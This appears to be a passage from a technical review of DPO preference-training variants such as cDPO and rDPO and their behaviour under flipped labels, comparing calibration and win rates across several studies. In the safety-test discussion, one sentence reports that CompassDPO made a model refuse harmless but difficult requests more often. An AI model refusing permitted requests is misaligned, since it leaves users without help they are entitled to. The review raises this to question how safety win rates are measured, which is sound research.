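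Xiao and colleagues attribute this to preference collapse. After training on a pair of responses, the model gives the chosen one a larger share of their combined probability than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

If this explanation is right, cDPO may help less than expected, because a calibrated σ(h) doesn't prevent collapse. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and 73% of people prefer the first. The correct margin is 1. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the first response 73% of their combined probability. At β = 0.1, the same margin requires a log-ratio gap of 10 nats, and the first response gets 99.995%. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, cDPO allows a gap of 22 nats. β therefore affects how strongly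 the policy favors one response more than ε does. The effect on answer letters is harder to predict, since preference pairs usually contain long responses and any change in the letters comes from generalization.

DPO doesn't always raise the calibration error. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. They also reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

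| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

ECE fell after DPO, although Xie and colleagues argue that DPO causes overconfidence. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, but accuracy rose by 0.031 and ECE fell by 0.046, so something else probably contributed. The drop in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what DPO does to a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning.

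*TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant that gives uncertain pairs less weight, reports average ECEs of 0.112 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.101 for DPO and 0.087 for its own method. These ECEs are based on confidence signals from verifiers and judges, so they aren't comparable with ECEs based on the probabilities a model gives its own answers. Other stages of training also affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that attributes poor calibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data.

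No 2025 or 2026 study appears to compare answer calibration after DPO with and without smoothing in the preference loss. The closest experiments are by Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), who apply smoothing to supervised fine-tuning, where the labels are the next tokens of a text, in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They find that smoothing can preserve calibration but loses much of its effect in some settings, which they link to the size of the model's hidden layers and vocabulary.

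After DPO, Xiao and colleagues trained further on multiple-choice questions, applying label smoothing to the correct answers. They compared this with temperature scaling and with their own method, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 questions. The table gives the ECE on test questions from the same sources.

| Model | DPO | Smoothed answers | Temperature scaling | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
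| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Smoothing the answers helped one model substantially and the other two only slightly. On questions from a different benchmark, it lowered ECE for all three models, but their accuracy fell by 2 to 7 percentage points. Temperature scaling did better on the familiar questions and can't change accuracy. For developers concerned with a model's confidence in its own answers, the evidence for temperature scaling and supervised fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence for a smoothed DPO loss.

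## Do conservative losses produce better responses?

Calibration matters to developers who use σ(h) as a probability, but most developers care more about whether the model writes better responses. Published results on whether cDPO improves responses are mixed. Since 2024, cDPO has outperformed plain DPO by more than 30 percentage points in one setting and underperformed it by about 10 in another.

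Nearly all of these tests measure win rate, but the opponent may be the model before preference training, the chosen responses in the dataset, or a model trained with DPO, so a 60% win rate in one test can't be compared with 60% in another. Sampling error also varies with the number of prompts. Near a 50% win rate, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 prompts and 5.6 points with 80.

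### The 2024 tests

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on writing positive film reviews with the IMDb dataset and on answering prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. On both tasks, rDPO was more robust to noisy labels than plain DPO and other losses in use at the time. The set-up suited rDPO because the experimenters either knew the flip rate or tuned ε.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* found that cDPO performed worse than DPO. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans, DPO's plans beat PaLM 2-L's in 83.2% of comparisons, and cDPO's did so in 76.0%. With 861 test goals, the 7.2-point difference is more than three times its standard error. cDPO also trailed DPO after the experimenters flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, even though cDPO's derivation assumes that some labels are flipped. The experimenters gave cDPO a soft label for each pair and the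 same β as DPO, so the result is little evidence about how cDPO performs with a uniform ε and its own β.

cDPO with a uniform ε beat DPO in only two of the ten cases that Liang and colleagues tested. MMPO, which uses cDPO's loss with soft labels based on ratings, produced better responses than DPO. Kim and colleagues could adjust the size of MMPO's targets for each model, whereas the soft labels on Plasma Plan came directly from the judge's probabilities. This difference may explain why soft labels helped in MMPO and hurt on Plasma Plan, but no experiment has tested this.

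### A test that cDPO won

The best results for cDPO come from *When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025), which proposes flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). FA-DPO fits a small logistic model that predicts the chance that a label is flipped from the two responses' lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards. It uses that chance in the exact likelihood in place of a single ε, and training alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

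In this test, the experimenters used another logistic model on the same kinds of features to choose which labels to flip, rather than flipping them at random. They reversed the label of every pair that the model scored above 0.8, and adjusted the model so that 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs crossed that threshold. They then trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for one pass over the data. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's responses to 1,000 prompts with those of the model before preference training.

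cDPO had a higher win rate than DPO in all eight settings with flipped labels. On UltraFeedback, its lead was 7.7 points at 10% flips, 9.7 at 20%, 1.9 at 30% and 2.7 at 40%. On HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's conversations with better-written chosen responses, the lead was between 17 and 32 points.

On HH-Golden, the DPO model trained on clean labels beat its starting point on 87.0% of prompts. With 10% of labels flipped, it won on only 34.1%, so preference training had made its responses worse, even though the model still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly. cDPO reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Its win rate was 57.0% with 10% of labels flipped and 37.8% with 30% flipped.

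The UltraFeedback result is weaker than it looks. DPO's win rate was 60.1% at 10% flips, 56.4% at 20%, 64.7% at 30% and 64.4% at 40%. More flips should lower the win rate, but it rose by more than 8 points between 20% and 30%, which is almost as large as cDPO's biggest lead. At 40% flips, the DPO model ranked only 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing, yet it beat its starting point on 64% of prompts. Much of the win rate on this dataset must therefore come from something other than learning which response is better.

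With larger models, cDPO's lead mostly disappeared. The experimenters trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped, and used GPT-4o as the judge. cDPO differed from DPO by +1.6 and 0 points for Llama and by +2.0 and −0.8 points for Mistral, all small enough to be sampling error.

FA-DPO had the highest win rate in every setting with flipped labels. On HH-Golden with 40% of labels flipped, it reached 78.6%, compared with 49.1% for cDPO. The test favoured FA-DPO because the flips followed a logistic rule of the same form that it fits, but its flip model received only the response lengths, which made its task harder.

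### A safety test with mixed results

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO variants on safety. In each batch, its method mixes the loss for the reversed label into the loss of the few pairs whose margins most strongly contradict their labels, starting after the first 30% of training. It then pulls the largest losses towards the batch's 70th percentile, so that a few pairs can't dominate an update.

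Training used about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators marked the safer of two responses, and ran for one epoch at β = 0.1. The win rate is the share of about 3,000 test pairs on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen response.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with randomly flipped preference labels. At flip rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30%, the win rates were 44.2, 45.1, 43.2 and 41.8 for DPO, 45.3, 44.4, 43.9 and 42.7 for cDPO, and 46.5, 46.3, 44.1 and 43.0 for rDPO. They write that cDPO and rDPO slow the loss from flipped labels, but these win rates don't support that. Between 0 and 30% flips, DPO lost 2.4 points, less than either cDPO or rDPO. cDPO never led DPO by more than 1.1 points, about one standard error, and was behind at 10% flips.

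They also measured how often the models gave unsafe responses to prompts designed to elicit them. MD-Judge, one of their two safety classifiers, flagged cDPO's responses as unsafe more often than DPO's at every flip rate, for instance 71.3% against 69.1% at 30% flips. The other classifier flagged cDPO's responses less often than DPO's at every rate except 10%.

Flipped labels could erase only a small gain for Pythia-2.8B, because DPO on the original labels had raised its win rate just 4 points from the 40.2% it had before any fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B gained more than 26 points each, which makes them a better test of the losses. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 7. Liu and colleagues trained these three models only on the original labels.

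cDPO had a lower win rate than DPO on all three models, and rDPO had a higher one. The win rates for DPO, cDPO and rDPO were 69.2%, 59.5% and 82.1% on Llama-3-8B; 75.8%, 67.7% and 82.7% on Qwen2.5-7B; and 73.7%, 72.9% and 81.3% on Llama-3.2-3B. Across four other safety benchmarks, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 22.9% of the time after DPO, 30.7% after cDPO and 4.0% after rDPO.

rDPO's lead on the original labels is too large to come from correcting flips unless many of the dataset's own labels are wrong. It could also come from rDPO's stronger push, which would help if one epoch of DPO is too little training.

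### Two tests that cDPO lost

Cho and colleagues published posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO) in August 2026. It compares each pair's margin with a running average of recent margins and assigns weights to the possibilities that the label is correct, that the label is flipped, and that the pair is a tie. It then trains on a mixture of the DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

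They trained three models on the original UltraFeedback labels for one epoch at β = 0.01 and compared each loss with DPO on seven sets of prompts. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged the responses. cDPO's win rate averaged 46.1% and was above 50% in three of the 21 comparisons. Two of those three were on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. They don't give cDPO's ε in their baseline details, and they leave cDPO out of their test with flipped labels.

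Their rDPO baseline averaged 48.7%, but it may not be the loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, because in the list of baselines they cite a paper by Park and colleagues about response length instead.

Luo and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the losses under random label flips. Their method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), appeared in October 2026 and replaces 1 − ε in the exact likelihood with a reliability weight between 0 and 1 for each pair. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's margin clearly contradicts the label.

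They took the benchmark and evaluation code from Cho and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs with β = 0.01, using three random seeds for each setting. For cDPO and rDPO, they set ε to the true flip rate. They then used Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO models trained on clean labels for the same length of time.

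With 10%, 20% and 30% of preference labels flipped, the win rates were 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5 for DPO, 43.9, 36.6 and 29.9 for cDPO, and 49.4, 46.6 and 40.0 for rDPO. cDPO was 2.0, 5.1 and 4.6 points behind DPO. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.8 points for every figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between cDPO and DPO at 20% and 30% flips. At 10%, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error.

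Even with 30% of their training labels flipped, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were preferred to DPO trained on clean labels. RW-DPO's win rates were 53.4% to 55.1%, and PLC-DPO's were 53.7% to 54.2%.

Finding the flipped labels doesn't seem to explain this. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's correction fell on flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, the share equaled the flip rate (10%, 20% and 30%), as it would if the pairs were chosen at random. RW-DPO's shares were higher, at 26%, 43% and 51%, but at the lower two flip rates most of its correction still fell on unflipped pairs. Models trained with the two methods wrote equally good responses.

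Cho and colleagues do report that PLC-DPO detects randomly flipped labels. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an unmodified pair 73% of the time. They measured this over the whole run, while Luo and colleagues recomputed the weights from the final version of a smaller model. The timing may explain the different results, since a model that has learned the flipped labels by the end of training would no longer contradict them, but neither study tested this.

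PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both reduce or reverse the influence of pairs that strongly contradict the model, whatever the reason for the contradiction. An experiment by Cho and colleagues supports the idea that this matters more than pulling margins towards zero in general. Over four sets of prompts, PLC-DPO's average win rate was 59.0%. It fell to 51.6% without the reversed loss and to 57.6% without the loss that pulls margins towards zero. That second loss is the part most like cDPO, though it acts mainly on pairs whose margins are near the running average.

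### The comparisons side by side

The table gives win rates in percent. Where a study tried several flip rates, the row shows the result for 20%. "By rule" means that the study chose which labels to flip based on features of the pair.

| Test | Flips | β; ε for cDPO | Judge; opponent | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*: PaLM 2-XS, Plasma Plan | none | 0.1; a soft label per pair | PaLM 2-L; PaLM 2-L's plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | not tested |
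| *When Human Preferences Flip*: Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% by rule | not in the main text | DeepSeek-V3; starting model | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.9 |
| The same: Pythia-1B, HH-Golden | 20% by rule | not in the main text | DeepSeek-V3; starting model | 30.0 | 62.3 | 53.6 |
| The same: Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% by rule | not in the main text | GPT-4o; starting model | 62.9 | 64.5 | 59.8 |
| The same: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% by rule | not in the main text | GPT-4o; starting model | 45.8 | 47.8 | 44.8 |
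| Liu and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 20% random | 0.1; not listed | GPT-4.1 mini; chosen responses | 43.2 | 43.9 | 44.1 |
| The same: Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | none | 0.1; not listed | GPT-4.1 mini; chosen responses | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| Cho and colleagues: average of three models, UltraFeedback | none | 0.01; not listed | Skywork-Reward-V2; DPO | 50 | 46.1 | 48.7 (loss uncertain) |
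| Luo and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 20% random | 0.01; 0.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2; DPO on clean labels | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |

### Too much push or too little

In five of the eight rows that include all three losses, DPO's win rate lies between those of cDPO and rDPO. This would be expected if the losses differ mainly in how hard and how long they push the policy away from the reference policy. cDPO pushes less than DPO, and rDPO, which amounts to smoothing at a negative rate, pushes more. If a DPO run ends before the policy has moved far enough, rDPO should do better and cDPO worse. If the run has moved the policy too far, the order should reverse. This is a conjecture, because none of these tests compared the losses at the same distance from the reference policy.

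The tests by Luo and colleagues fit this account well. After one epoch, the win rates for DPO, cDPO and rDPO were within 1.4 points of each other at every flip rate, as the analysis of the first training steps would predict. They separated in the second epoch. With 20% of labels flipped, that epoch raised the win rate by 16.5 points for rDPO, 11.6 for DPO and 7.1 for cDPO. Even with clean labels, it raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%, so these policies were still improving quickly after the first epoch.

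cDPO also has a much nearer stopping point in this test. Suppose all annotators would prefer the same response and the network treats similar pairs alike. At β = 0.01, DPO then settles at a log-ratio gap of 220 nats with 10% flips, 139 with 20% and 85 with 30%. With ε equal to the flip rate, cDPO settles at 152, 75 and 32 nats. rDPO has no finite stopping point. A smaller β would let cDPO move further, but Luo and colleagues used the same β for every loss. They also didn't report how large the margins became.

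The safety results also fit the conjecture. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a single epoch, the models may well have been undertrained, and rDPO performed far better. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO got worse as they increased the batch size, and suggested that larger batches mix more conflicting pairs. A simpler possible explanation is that larger batches mean fewer updates in one epoch.

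On HH-Golden, cDPO and rDPO both beat DPO by wide margins at every flip rate, although cDPO trains the model to separate preferred from rejected responses less strongly than DPO does, and rDPO more strongly. If DPO's problem were that it separates them too strongly, rDPO should have done worse than DPO. No published experiment explains why both helped.

Training length is also hard to compare across studies. Luo and colleagues used a subset of UltraFeedback, so one epoch was about 310 updates. Cho and colleagues used the full dataset at the same batch size, which made one epoch about 1,000 updates. Their single epoch therefore had more updates than the two epochs Luo and colleagues ran.

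### Whether anyone tuned ε

None of the four recent studies describes, in its main text, a search over ε for cDPO on a language model. Luo and colleagues set ε to the true flip rate in those runs, and Liu and colleagues say they followed the settings recommended in the original papers. A search that included small values of ε should rarely do much worse than DPO. The large losses in these tests therefore show that a particular ε was too high for the β and run length, not that every smoothing rate is harmful.

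The new methods had an advantage in these comparisons. Liu and colleagues varied their method's three main settings on Pythia-2.8B and chose the defaults using scores on the same test data that their tables use. Cho and colleagues compared three versions of PLC-DPO on their evaluation sets and used one of them throughout. Luo and colleagues were more careful, choosing RW-DPO's main setting by its loss on validation data at one flip rate and one seed, and then keeping it fixed.

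### Random flips and flips by rule

The type of label noise may also matter. A model can't predict random flips on new prompts, so they mostly weaken its preferences. Flips that follow a rule can teach it a general but wrong preference, such as favoring the worse response whenever both are long. A soft target would limit how confident the model becomes in that preference, which might explain why cDPO did best in the test that flipped labels by rule.

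The simulations by Luo and colleagues count against this, because cDPO and DPO learned practically the same preferences even when the flips followed an irrelevant feature. But the simulated model was linear and couldn't memorize individual pairs as a language model can. Settling the question would require training one language model on both kinds of flips with everything else held fixed.

### Seeds

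Cho and colleagues ran each of the 21 comparisons once, but they also trained DPO with three seeds and compared all three models with the seed-42 model. The average win rates were 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9% on UltraFeedback and 41.3% on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. The seed-42 model should score 50% against itself, so the other two must have averaged about 46%, 45% and 37%.

Two ordinary DPO models thus lost to a third by about as much as cDPO did, or more. On UltraFeedback, cDPO's win rates against DPO were 46.8%, 49.2% and 48.6% for the three models. If seed 42 produced an unusually good DPO model, every method in the main comparison was measured against a strong baseline, and cDPO's average win rate of 46.1% would be weak evidence that it is worse than DPO.

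Luo and colleagues average three seeds for each loss and for the opponent, so one lucky run can't produce the ranking. *When Human Preferences Flip* gives only one win rate per setting, with no spread across training runs, and the jumps in its UltraFeedback results suggest that the spread may be large.

### Decoding

Luo et al. and Cho et al. both used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. This could put a conservative loss at a disadvantage. Suppose the starting model gives a good continuation a probability of 30% and a bad one 70%. If training shifts the log-ratio by 0.7 nats in favour of the good one, its probability rises to 46%, but greedy decoding still always picks the bad one. A shift of 1 nat raises it to 54%, and greedy decoding then always picks the good one. With ordinary sampling, the two shifts would lead to almost equally good responses.

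A loss that moves the policy less should look worse under greedy decoding until it changes the policy enough to alter the most probable token. It could instead look better if a stronger push damages the most probable response. No study has compared cDPO and DPO under both greedy decoding and sampling, so how much the decoding method matters is unknown.

### Judges

All the judges in the recent tests were models, and changing the judge can considerably alter the size of a result. With Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO beat DPO on 61.4% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 76.9% of Vicuna prompts when Skywork-Reward-V2 was the judge. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the figures were 56.8% and 61.3%. PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but its lead on Vicuna fell by more than half. Claude judged only 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so that comparison is less exact. The check did not include cDPO.

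A judge's preferences can also differ from the training labels. Cho and colleagues found that the preferences of Skywork-Reward-V2, the judge in their main tests, differ from the UltraFeedback labels on 22.9% of pairs. A method that fits the labels less closely could therefore win more comparisons, whether the labels or the judge's preferences are wrong.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, cDPO ranked 66.2% of clean test pairs correctly after two epochs, averaged over the three flip rates, followed by DPO at 65.2%, rDPO at 64.6%, RW-DPO at 63.0% and PLC-DPO at 62.4%. The ranking by win rate is exactly the reverse, apart from a near-tie between the last two methods. This is consistent with the objective-mismatch argument that fitting preferences and writing good text are different tasks. The same result would also occur if the judge's preferences differed from those in the labels, and the experiment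 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In the safety tests, the judge chose the safer response, so a model that refuses too often could do well. Liu and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO refused harmless but difficult requests more often than DPO did. A lower safety win rate for cDPO doesn't necessarily mean that its responses are less useful.

### Who ran the tests, and on what noise

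Almost every comparison described here comes from researchers proposing a rival to cDPO, who had more reason to tune their own method than to find the best ε and β for a baseline. Their results are therefore more reliable where cDPO does well than where it does badly, though the bad results aren't necessarily wrong. The ranking of rDPO, DPO and cDPO by Luo and colleagues is more trustworthy than most because none of the three was their own method.

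The noise is also mostly artificial. Nearly all the studies flipped labels at random, and the one exception used a rule that the experimenters wrote. Real errors are often systematic but follow no known rule, and they are mixed with honest disagreement.

Cho and colleagues ran the closest thing to a natural test, using Anthropic's original helpful and harmless conversations, an older dataset with many noisy labels. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 56.5% against DPO trained on the same data, and their rDPO baseline had 52.0%. Every method eventually got worse with more training because the training responses were worse than what the starting model could already write, a problem that better handling of wrong labels can't fix. The experiment did not include cDPO.
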